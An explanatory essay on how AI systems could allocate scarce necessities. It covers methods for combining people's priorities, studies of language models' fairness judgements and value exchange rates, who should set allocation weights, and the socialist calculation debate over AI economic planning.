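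Participants repeatedly chose between two possible recipients, described by seven features such as local poverty, travel distance and the time since the last donation. The researchers built a model of each participant's priorities, and participants could check whether it represented them. For each new donation, every model ranked the possible recipients, and the algorithm combined the rankings with a Borda count, which gives a recipient more points the higher each model ranks it.

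Lee and colleagues reported that the algorithm improved the distribution of food and that the process exposed inconsistencies in how the charity had been making decisions. The Borda count also avoids comparing how strongly different people feel, since every ranking assigns the same set of points. However, its ordering of two options can depend on a third, which is a problem addressed in Arrow's theorem. Suppose three of five participants rank a shelter above a pantry above a school, and the other two rank the pantry above the school above the shelter. With two points for first place and one for second, the pantry beats the shelter by seven points to six. If the school closes, the shelter beats the pantry by three votes to two, although nobody has changed how they rank the two.

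### Describing a method by its effect on people

Wojtowicz and colleagues propose a way to compare methods for combining people's judgements so that an AI system's choices fit what people want. They describe each method by how much better or worse off it leaves each participant than if the system had chosen at random.

They assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's features, such as years of life gained and years on the waiting list. For each choice between A and B, the system's impact is

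**impact = (A's features − B's features) × (chance of choosing A − ½)**

The overall impact is the average impact over all the choices the system will face. Its effect on a person's welfare is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight on it.

Suppose patient A would gain six more years of life from a kidney than patient B but has waited two years less. A nurse gives a weight of one to both a year of life and a year of waiting. A patients' advocate gives a weight of one to a year of life and four to a year of waiting.

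| How often A gets the kidney | Effect on the nurse | Effect on the advocate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Three times in four | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Half the time | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Maximising the total means always choosing A. If the designers add a floor so that nobody may do worse than under a coin toss, the system has to toss the coin, and the whole gain is lost because one person objects. If the system makes many kinds of choices, it could instead make it up to the advocate in cases where the nurse cares less. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that finding the best system under such floors is a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve easily. As with the floor for water on the truck, the result is the same as giving extra weight to whoever is at the floor.

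Their analysis also finds implicit weights in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train language models on many people's pooled choices between pairs of replies. If the training questions match those the system will face, this method has the same average effect on each person's welfare as settling each question by the answer of a randomly chosen participant. Developers therefore set the weights when they decide whom to recruit, even if they think they have avoided choosing any.

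Letting a random participant settle each question removes the incentive to exaggerate, because a participant's answer matters only when that participant is drawn. But it ignores how strongly the others feel. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that this method produced 15.7 per cent less welfare than maximising total welfare in kidney data from earlier surveys, and 31 per cent less in the WeBuildAI data. Participants mostly agreed about which features counted in a recipient's favour and differed over how much, which kept the losses from being larger.

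### How far to trust the linear assumption

A weighted sum gives the tenth year on a waiting list the same weight as the first. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested this assumption by adding a squared term for each feature, which lets later years count for more or less than earlier ones. For 77 people who had each answered hundreds of kidney questions, the share of answers predicted correctly rose from 87.8 to 89.1 per cent. Acting on the weighted sum would have lost only about 1.1 per cent of welfare, as measured by the model with squared terms.

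In the food data, the curved model predicted slightly worse than the linear one, 77.6 per cent compared with 79.5. This is only weak evidence that people's priorities were linear, because 19 participants with 45 answers each probably provided too little data to estimate twice as many weights per person. Neither test let the importance of one feature depend on another. A participant may think that distance hardly matters when an organisation has had no food for a month, and a sum of separate terms cannot express this.

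Like other weighted sums, this one cannot represent the preferences of anyone who values a coin toss for its own sake, as a fair way to settle equal claims.

The calculation adds up the welfare of the survey's respondents, not that of the patients, and "welfare" here means how well the decisions suit the respondents' priorities. It also treats more predictable answers as a sign of stronger feeling, so a decisive respondent counts for more in the sum than a hesitant one who cares just as much. This is another unproven comparison between people, and it would be hard to defend in a kidney programme.

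### Twenty language models hand out work

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 language models as allocators. In each of 63 simulations, a model assigned 50 general-knowledge or mathematics questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. If a recipient failed, the allocator could pass the question to another. The study treated each question received as a job opportunity, so a recipient with more questions counted as better off.

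They measured equality as one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality, so equality was one when everyone received the same number of questions. Efficiency was the number of correct answers divided by their cost, which rose with answer length. They multiplied the two to get the overall score.

| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: whoever has had the fewest questions | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
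| Rule: the most efficient recipients so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models were strongly utilitarian, putting output ahead of equality. The models shared out the work much less equally than random allocation would have, but the most efficient of them reached only 69.5, little more than half of what a simple rule achieved. They produced a lot of inequality with surprisingly little benefit, which looks more like poor allocation than commitment to a principle. GPT-5-High and other models with high scores for general conversation seem to have relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on the recipients' performance. The comparison with the rules is also somewhat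 unfair, because the models saw only the last three rounds while the rules used running totals.

Small changes to the instructions shifted the results. When Shi and colleagues threatened ten of the models with penalties for inequality, equality rose by 0.08 on average and efficiency fell by 6.3. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one sentence of explanation lowered its equality from 0.59 to 0.45. If an agency took its weights from a language model, the weights would therefore depend on how it phrased the request.

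### Eleven models and rare diseases

Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*. They gave 11 models 208 short cases about patients with rare diseases. Each case ended in a choice between two medically defensible actions, and the model had to reply with a single letter. The researchers had labelled each action with the ethical value it served, but the models could not see the labels.

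The models chose actions labelled "justice" most often, in 57 to 70 per cent of the cases in which they appeared, depending on the model. Zhao and colleagues divided justice into need, equity, equality and overall benefit, and found that the models' choices leaned towards equality and away from need.

The two studies tested several of the same models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, so their conflicting results are unlikely to come from differences between models and mostly come from differences between the tasks. In the benchmark by Shi and colleagues, efficiency means correct answers for the money spent, whereas a utilitarian would add up how much the recipients gain. No recipient in the benchmark is sicker or hungrier than another, and each gains the same from a question, so a utilitarian who cared only about the recipients would have no reason to prefer the more able ones.

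In the rare-disease study, Zhao and colleagues define "equality" unusually, by whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it takes a disproportionate share of a limited budget. If a committee could spend $2 million on gene therapy for one child or on ordinary treatment for 200 other patients, refusing the gene therapy would count as a choice for equality, but a utilitarian would probably refuse it too. A model could therefore behave the same way in both studies and be classed as utilitarian in one and egalitarian in the other.

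The setting of the cases also matters, because nearly all the cases about justice were decisions for a committee, and committees exist largely to share out budgets. The odds that the GPT models would choose the action that respected the patient's autonomy were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did. Zhao and colleagues report conflicts between justice and other principles, such as the patient's own benefit, but not between equal shares and need. GPT-4.1 wrote the first drafts of the cases, each model answered each case once, and no doctors or patients answered them for comparison. A better test would vary need, expected benefit and cost separately and ask the same models about every combination.

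### Where models and people part

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, compared models' answers with people's. They took a published survey about two patients who need the same kidney, one of whom had damaged his health by drinking heavily, smoking or using drugs. They put its questions to 12 models, seven of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of 19 versions.

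People and models held such a patient about equally responsible for his behaviour, with average ratings of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. But 67.6 per cent of the people gave the kidney to the other patient, compared with 9.4 per cent of answers from models with extended reasoning and 24.7 per cent from those without. The models mostly chose to decide at random. They also rated deciding by the patient's behaviour as more unfair than people did, at 5.6 out of seven compared with 3.9.

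An earlier kidney study by John Dickerson and colleagues had found that language models rarely choose to toss a coin. Hosseini and colleagues changed the wording of the random option and their own result did not change, so they attribute the difference between the studies to the scenario. Their two patients differ only in the behaviour, so a model that disregards it has no other basis for choosing between them.

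Counting this gap as an error by the models would be a mistake. Hosseini and colleagues point out that there is no consensus for penalising patients for their habits, and many doctors would object to it. But a hospital that adopted a model's weights believing that the model agrees with people about responsibility would be surprised by how it allocated kidneys.

In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked instead whether someone who receives a share of a treasure finds it acceptable. Four people divide ten objects that cannot be split, and each object has a stated value to the person answering. Seven models answered the same yes-or-no questions as 150 people and matched their individual answers only 55 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. The newest model, GPT-5.6-Terra, matched 61 per cent of answers.

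Most of the models accepted a division if it was envy-free, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's share. But they were much less willing than people to accept the approximate kinds of fairness that are often the best available when goods cannot be split. If three families have to share two tents, a program that requires an envy-free division will reject every offer. The models also almost never made a swap that helped someone else but left themselves worse off, whereas a fair number of people did.

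Han and colleagues then trained two models on the human answers. One improved on some of the questions, but largely by giving the most common answer regardless of whether the division was fair. The other became much worse at predicting when people would swap. The researchers suspect that the data set was too small. Even with more data, a single model that gives one answer could not represent a population that is split. The study also left out need and merit, so it covers how models judge shares between equals, not who should get the last dose of a medicine.

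### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika, Xuwang Yin and colleagues tried to infer the whole value systems of language models from their choices. They repeatedly asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, each described in a sentence, such as saving a number of lives in a particular country or receiving a sum of money. They then gave each outcome an average utility and a spread, chosen to match how often the model picked it over others. Larger models' choices fitted these utilities better and contained fewer cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

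To compare goods, they fitted a curve for each one:

**utility of N units = a·ln(N) + b**

Setting the curves for two goods equal gives the exchange rate between them. By this measure, GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan above lives in China, and lives in China above lives in the United States. Its exchange rate between American and Japanese lives was roughly ten to one.

Such large exchange rates can come from mild tendencies. Suppose a model picks one life in country Y over one life in country X 79 per cent of the time. If every outcome has a spread of one, the utility difference is about 1.15. When both curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(1.15/a).

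| Slope a | Lives in X that equal one life in Y |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 100 |

The less a model's choices respond to the number of lives, the more extreme the exchange rate becomes. A rate of 100 to one may therefore reflect the model's weak response to quantity more than a lower value placed on lives in country X. It is also strange to assume that value grows with the logarithm of lives saved, because this implies that going from one life saved to two adds as much value as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

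Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell raised a more basic objection in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They found that models' stated preferences often changed with details of the question that should not matter. When they repeated the comparison of countries and let GPT-4o answer that it had no preference, the apparent ranking largely disappeared. A forced choice can make a slight habit, such as favouring the first option, look like a value. Mazeika and colleagues had asked each question in both orders to cancel out that habit, but did not offer indifference as an answer.

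The measurements are still useful. If a program must choose between two districts and cannot abstain, its tendencies under forced choice will affect people, so an agency should test for them before it lets a model allocate anything. That is not a reason to adopt those tendencies as weights, and Mazeika and colleagues did not recommend doing so. They proposed retraining models to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly, though in their experiment a language model simulated the citizens.

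### Who has the right to decide?

Weights can be stable and precise and still have no authority over the people they affect. In *The Political Economy of AI*, Kasy (2024) observes that an AI system maximises a single measurable objective, while the people it affects have conflicting ones. Almost any choice of objective therefore creates winners and losers, and somebody has to decide whose gains outweigh whose losses. Kasy argues that this requires public debate and binding collective decisions about the objectives and about the data and computers needed to pursue them.

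The argument for letting experts set the weights is that allocation depends on facts most people do not know, such as how long a patient will live with a new liver. Experts may also be more consistent and have less to gain from the result. But a survival estimate does not determine whether ten years for one patient matter more than two years each for five. The Global Burden of Disease study's weight for blindness also depended heavily on whom the researchers asked and how they asked.

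People who depend on the good know things that designers overlook. The food bank directors on Feeding America's committee foresaw that open bidding would favour organisations with staff to watch the auctions. People who must live with a decision also have a strong claim to a say in it. But they are competing for the same supply, and those who attend meetings are rarely the worst off. Nineteen participants could tell 412 Food Rescue a good deal about its priorities, though they could not speak for everyone who eats the food.

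Elected bodies can bind everyone, and voters can remove them. But a majority may care little about prisoners, migrants or people with an unpopular illness. Their decisions can also be short-lived. The American income weights, for example, lasted only until the government changed. An agency that runs a housing list for twenty years cannot easily reverse its priorities every four years, though some will see such reversals as democracy working properly.

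Language models have the weakest claim to set the weights. Nobody elected them, they won't go without water if the weights are wrong, and a company can change their answers with an update. Wojtowicz and colleagues note that whoever sets the weights and floors in their framework has a great deal of power, and they leave open who that should be.

The job of setting weights can be divided. A city council could fix the minimum ration and the range of permissible weights for the tanker's water, because those are choices about how citizens should treat one another. Residents could decide what counts as a special need, such as arthritis or a newborn baby. Doctors could estimate the harm from going short, and a language model could help to sort written requests, with a person checking the results. Every household would need a way to see its weight and appeal against it. Courts or anti-discrimination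 laws would have to limit all these decisions, since neither a popular vote nor an expert panel should be able to set a minority's weight at zero.

This works less well where the people who pay for a necessity and the people who need it belong to different electorates. Refugee camp residents usually have no vote in the country that hosts them or in the countries that fund their water. The donors' parliaments can legitimately decide how much to spend, but they are not accountable to the residents. An elected committee of residents could set the weights within that budget, provided the agency agreed to follow them even when its staff disagreed.

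## Could an AI plan the supply of necessities without market prices?

The tanker's program divides water that somebody has already pumped, cleaned and loaded. A program that planned the water supply would also have to choose how much water to treat, how to treat it, and how much electricity and labour to take from other uses. In a market economy it could compare the prices of these inputs. Economists have argued for a century about whether anyone could plan production well without such prices. They call this the socialist calculation debate, and AI has revived it.

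### Can physical units replace money?

After the First World War, the economist Otto Neurath argued that wartime planning had shown a government could run a complex economy. He also argued that money would become unnecessary, and wanted planners to work in physical units, such as tonnes of coal. *AI and Economic Calculation*, a post on the economist Lynne Kiesling's blog Knowledge Problem, recounts the dispute that followed in Vienna.

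Physical units are enough if only one input is scarce, because the best method is then the one that uses the least of it. Ludwig von Mises replied in 1920 that production uses many scarce inputs at once. Suppose a waterworks can treat a cubic metre of water in two ways, and labour costs $2 an hour.

| | Electricity | Labour | Cost if electricity is 20 cents per kWh | Cost if electricity is 50 cents per kWh |
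|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric pump | 2 kWh | 3 minutes | $0.50 | $1.10 |
| Hand pump | 0.5 kWh | 15 minutes | $0.60 | $0.75 |

The physical quantities are the same in both cases, but which method is cheaper depends on the price of electricity. Converting everything into hours of labour, as some socialists proposed, would ignore the scarcity of electricity. Mises assumed that the planners were benevolent and had already settled which final goods to make. He still thought they would fail, because he believed means of production have meaningful prices only if owners can buy and sell them.

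In the 1930s the socialist economist Oskar Lange answered that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error, raising the price of any input that ran short and lowering the price of any that piled up. Households would still choose their goods and jobs in markets. After computers arrived, he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age".

Friedrich Hayek, Mises's ally, thought Lange's method missed the problem because it assumed that somebody already knew the efficient ways to produce everything. Hayek argued that this knowledge is scattered among millions of people and keeps changing. Much of it is also tacit, meaning that people can use it but cannot fully put it into words. For example, a plant operator may hear that a pump is about to fail, but have nowhere to record the sound on the forms she fills in. Market prices let her use what she knows while taking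 account of conditions elsewhere. If diesel becomes expensive, she uses less of it without needing to know why it is scarce.

### Kantorovich's valuations

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to calculate prices for inputs that nobody trades. He used linear programming, a method for maximising a weighted sum of outputs subject to limits on inputs. The solution gives each input a shadow price, which he called its "objectively determined valuation".

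Suppose a town has 600 kWh of electricity a day and plenty of everything else. A cubic metre of clean water takes 2 kWh and a batch of bread takes 5 kWh. The town can use up to 200 cubic metres of water and 100 batches of bread. If the planners give 6 points to each cubic metre and 10 to each batch, they maximise

**6 × water + 10 × bread, subject to 2 × water + 5 × bread ≤ 600**

Water earns 3 points per kWh and bread earns 2. The best plan therefore treats all 200 cubic metres of water, which takes 400 kWh, and uses the remaining 200 kWh to bake 40 batches of bread. One more kWh would bake a fifth of a batch, worth 2 points, so the shadow price of electricity is 2 points per kWh.

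An engineer who finds a way to save half a kWh per cubic metre can work out that the saving is worth one point per cubic metre, even if she has never seen the bakery. Dapprich and Greenwood (2024) argue in *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* that shadow prices could therefore guide people with local knowledge much as market prices do.

However, the shadow price depends on the points as well as on the pumps and ovens.

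| Points for a batch of bread | Cubic metres of water | Batches of bread | Shadow price of electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 40 | 2 |
| 14 | 200 | 40 | 2.8 |
| 16 | 50 | 100 | 3 |

Raising the value of bread from 14 to 16 points cuts the water supply by three quarters. A concave objective would make the change more gradual, but somebody would still have to decide how much bread is worth compared with water. Kantorovich's valuations are objective only in that anyone who starts from the same points and limits gets the same answer. If the planners copied the points from shop prices, the valuations would depend on who had money to spend.

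Kantorovich sometimes avoided points by fixing the proportions of goods and producing as many sets as possible. With two cubic metres of water per batch of bread, the town gets about 133 cubic metres and 67 batches. With three cubic metres per batch, it gets about 164 cubic metres and 55 batches. The planners then have to justify the proportions instead of the points.

### Computation, data and preferences

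Shalizi (2012), in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You*, asks whether a computer could have planned the whole Soviet economy in this way. For the best general methods he knew, the guaranteed number of steps is roughly proportional to

**(m + n)^1.5 × n² × log(1/ε)**

Here n is the number of quantities to choose, m is the number of constraints, and ε is the error the planners will tolerate. If m and n both grow a thousandfold, the calculation takes about 30 billion times as long.

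The Soviet Union made about 12 million distinct products in 1983. Shalizi generously supposes that a computer could solve a planning problem of that size in one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate quantity of each product for each place. With a thousand places, there are 12 billion quantities, and the calculation would take about a thousand years.

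Shalizi considers several ways out:

- Planners could calculate only the shadow prices and let managers do the rest, but no known method makes this easier than calculating the whole plan.
- They could accept a rougher plan, but this saves little time because the number of steps depends only on the logarithm of the error.
- They could divide the economy into separate problems, but these would all compete for the same workers.

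Fixed costs also make planning harder. A flight needs fuel and a crew even if it is nearly empty, and no general method can quickly solve large problems with such costs.

Planners also need accurate data about every resource and production method, and people have reasons to lie. Suppose the town's baker claims that a batch takes 6 kWh instead of 5. The plan will then require about 33 batches instead of 40, and the baker can meet this target with about 33 kWh to spare. Shalizi sees no good mathematical remedy for such misreporting.

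Even with perfect data, planners would need preferences about every product in every town, and nobody has that many preferences. Citizens could vote on summaries of rival plans, but officials would have to fill in the details, which also involve choices about what matters. People may also dislike the results of a plan they voted for, so planners need the kind of feedback that sales and unsold stock provide in a market.

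Shalizi argues that relying on markets is also a choice of values, one that favours people with money, so he does not conclude that markets should decide everything. He argues that markets work better when incomes are roughly equal. In his reply to critics, *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer* (2012), he adds that the difficulties with planning are "about scale, not principle". Planners can succeed if they have good data, a clear objective and a problem that is limited enough.

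### Faster computers and better methods

If Shalizi's formula is right, a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about seven times as many quantities in the same time. Better methods could help much more. Dapprich and Greenwood report a projection by Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist who supports planning, that a supercomputer could draw up a five-year plan for 200 million products in 22 minutes. His tests suggested that the time his algorithm needs grows only slightly faster than the number of products.

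The tests covered small economies, so the projection depends heavily on whether that pattern continues for larger ones. If it did, going from 200 million quantities to 12 billion would increase the computing time from 22 minutes to about 27 hours. If the time instead grew with the cube of the number of quantities, as Cockshott and Dapprich found for a standard method, it would take about nine years.

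Shalizi had criticised an earlier paper by Cockshott for solving an easier problem, adding up the inputs for a plan somebody had already chosen. In the example, that means calculating that 200 cubic metres of water and 40 batches of bread need 600 kWh, without considering whether the town should make something else. The criticism may not apply to Cockshott's later algorithm, but any test of that algorithm should require it to choose between products and methods.

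Dapprich's own model works at the level of whole sectors, without plans for individual firms. Dapprich and Greenwood acknowledge that adding this detail would make the calculation much harder.

### Can AI collect local knowledge?

In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) think AI weakens Hayek's argument by turning tacit knowledge into data that a firm can store and copy. A shopkeeper may once have known better than a distant executive which customers loved peppermint ice cream, but a chain can now learn this from its sales records.

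They model a head office and several local managers. If a manager's knowledge cannot leave her head, she should own the local equipment, because she then has more reason to keep learning. If the knowledge can move, owning everything centrally may be better. A sufficient condition for this, when the managers are alike, is

**λ > (N ÷ K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) ÷ (N − 1))**

N is the number of sites, and K is the number whose information head office can process. λ is the factor by which coordination raises the value of further investment, and α is the share of the uncoordinated value that a manager could realise alone. With ten clinics and an α of 0.2, λ has to be about 2.5 if head office can process information from five clinics. If AI lets it process information from all ten, a λ of about 1.24 is enough.

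This model is about who should own a firm's assets, and the firm can still buy its inputs at market prices. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also expect some local knowledge to remain hard to collect, especially about rare situations and unusual preferences. For example, a program trained on ordinary months at a clinic may handle flu well but snakebites badly. *The Algorithmic Calculation Problem*, a preprint about large AI models, argues that people who think these models solve Hayek's problem misunderstand what kind of knowledge the models contain.

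Planners also have to discover what people want. Dapprich and Greenwood describe a system in which households spend tokens on consumer goods. Planners raise the price of goods that run short and lower the price of those left on the shelves. They then compare these prices with the resources needed to make the goods. In the example, a batch of bread uses two and a half times as much electricity as a cubic metre of water, so if the bread sells for three times as many tokens, planners should have more baked. The weights then come from households instead of officials, although they depend on how many tokens each household gets. Shalizi reasonably asks how such a system differs from a market.

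### The case against an AI planner

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, argue that more computing power cannot replace the discoveries that people make by competing in markets. They think only prices, profits and losses reveal which of the many technically possible production methods are worth using. Dapprich and Greenwood reply that planners can enter a wide range of methods into an optimisation program and use it to find the best combination.

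The reply works for methods that somebody has already thought of and entered. To develop a new one, the engineer in the example needs time and materials to test her idea, and an incentive to do so. Dapprich and Greenwood suggest that inventors could receive extra consumer goods, but they admit that the plans they discuss do not directly address how to encourage innovation.

Gmeiner and Harper (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and economic planning*, also conclude that AI planning is not viable. But in their working paper, *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Calculation*, they say that AI seriously undermines the classic arguments of Mises and Hayek against planning. They worry more about unreliable data and people with reasons to distort it. One supply chain feeds another, so an error about steel can become an error about pumps and then about water. Programmers would also gain a lot of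 power, because they would have to turn vague political goals into exact formulas.

Gmeiner and Harper argue that markets have an advantage because a firm that keeps losing money has to close, while a planned economy would need some other way to stop its failures. They do not claim that markets avoid waste. Only about half of the American businesses founded in 2012 survived for five years.

Gmeiner and Harper also argue that an AI could not find the best use of resources even with perfect data, because it would have to pursue goals someone chose in advance. Their example is a drug costing hundreds of thousands of dollars that gives a dying patient two or three more months. A program told to preserve life would buy it, while a program told to get the most health from its budget would treat other people. This is a real difficulty, but prices alone would send the drug to whoever could pay for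 it. Gmeiner and Harper define the best use of a resource by who values it most at market prices, but the dispute is about whether market prices can show who values a necessity most.

### The debate in 2026

In July 2026 the journal *Emancipations* published Truitt and Busk's *The Calculation Debate in a New Century* (2026), a conversation between an economist from the Austrian school, which follows Mises and Hayek, and a socialist philosopher. *The Calculation Debate in a New Century* clearly sets out the Austrian position that economic calculation means being able to judge whether a project's benefits will exceed its costs and, afterwards, whether they did. On this view, the test is profit and loss, and it requires that people can buy and sell capital. The same special issue, *Economic Planning* (2026), also has essays on Yugoslav socialism and on farm planning in the Spanish region of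 Galicia.

A month later, the Property and Freedom Society's *Ammous Debunking the AI Can Solve the Socialist Calculation Problem Nonsense* (2026) made a similar argument about companies. It claimed that Amazon can plan for hundreds of millions of people, while a socialist minister in a country as small as Estonia could not, because Amazon has property rights and can compare its costs and revenues. The post is polemical, but this is a good answer to anyone who treats large companies as proof that planning works without markets, since Amazon plans its warehouses but buys vans and hires drivers at market prices.

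A free clinic makes a loss however many lives it saves, so profit and loss is a poor measure of its value. Its accounts can show whether it spends too much on bandages, but not whether its patients' lives are worth the cost.

### Which claims could be tested?

The claims about computation are the easiest to test. Researchers could publish a realistic model economy with billions of quantities, fixed costs and several ways to make each product, then measure how long the programs take to plan it.

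A health ministry could test part of Hayek's claim by letting a program order supplies for randomly chosen clinics while local managers order for the rest. It could then compare shortages, waste and patients' health between the two groups. The ministry could also check managers' reports against physical stock counts, before and after the reports start to affect deliveries, to see whether managers distort them. Success would show that the program can learn what clinics need, but not that it could plan the factories that make the supplies.

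Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers as AI improves. Some of these trends began long before modern AI. In the 1980s the American chain Mrs. Fields Cookies used software at its headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and when to give away samples. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would therefore have to compare similar firms that adopt it at different times or to different degrees.

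Gmeiner and Harper adapt the Turing test, which a machine passes if people cannot distinguish it from a human. In their version, an AI can plan an economy if the results are indistinguishable from those of a market. They acknowledge that a fully planned economy would have no market to compare with, and suggest asking instead whether people cooperate willingly and feel no more coerced than they would in a market. Comparing results with a market's is also a problem for necessities, because a plan that got insulin to people too poor to buy it would fail for producing different results.

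No experiment could settle the strictest version of Mises's claim, because if "calculation" means comparing profits and losses in markets for capital, planners without such markets by definition cannot calculate. Evidence can bear on the separate claim that they will therefore waste resources and leave people poorer. Martinelli (2024), in *An Agent-Based Approach to the Limits of Economic Planning*, thinks that neither Mises nor Hayek conclusively showed that central planning is impossible in principle.

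### Planning a few necessities inside a market economy

A program that plans only a few necessities can avoid much of this debate. Suppose it covers 10,000 types of food, medicine and water equipment in 1,000 places, which makes 10 million quantities to plan. Shalizi wrote in 2012 that a desktop computer could solve a linear problem of roughly that size in a few minutes. But the program can plan these goods separately only because it can buy steel, fuel and labour from the rest of the economy. The market prices of these inputs give it an estimate of what people elsewhere will have to give up when it uses them.

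Many public services already work this way. Shalizi points out that schools and police forces are free to the people who use them, though governments hire teachers and officers in the labour market. A health service that compares pounds spent per year of healthy life uses prices to measure costs but years of healthy life to measure benefits, so patients' wealth does not affect how the benefits are valued.

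Differences in wealth can still re-enter the plan through costs, however. Suppose electricity costs 20 cents per kWh everywhere, and the waterworks serves a rich district where labour costs $2 an hour and a poor one where it costs 50 cents. In the rich district, the electric pump is cheaper, at 50 cents per cubic metre against 60 for the hand pump. In the poor district, the hand pump is cheaper, at 22.5 cents against 42.5 for the electric pump. If the waterworks hires willing workers to pump, they may be glad of the wages. But if residents have to pump the water themselves, the program is valuing an hour of a poor person's time at a quarter of a rich person's.

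Prices also understate the cost when the agency buys enough to change them. Suppose it buys a third of a town's grain to give away, and the price rises from $1 to $1.50 a kilogram. A family that just misses qualifying for the free grain and buys 40 kilograms a month now pays $20 more each month. The agency could reduce the harm by importing grain or giving some of its grain to families like this one.

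Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, uses ideas from AI to ask which goods and institutions suit computerised planning. Piped water seems a good candidate because there is essentially one product, engineers understand the methods well, and demand is fairly predictable. Clothing seems a poor one because people want thousands of varieties and change their minds. Vaccines fall in between, because planners can often forecast how many doses children will need but cannot schedule the discovery of a better vaccine.

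A government that wants a guaranteed supply could also combine a quota with a market. Gmeiner and Harper describe how China let firms sell freely anything they produced beyond the state's targets. Suppose a mill makes 100 tonnes of flour and must sell 60 to the government at $200 a tonne, when the market price is $300. The quota costs the mill $6,000, but another tonne still earns it $300, so it has as much reason to expand as it would without the quota. If the government instead takes 60 per cent of whatever the mill produces, another tonne earns only $240. A planner that raised each mill's quota whenever its output rose would weaken the incentive in the same way, even if it forecast the need for flour perfectly.
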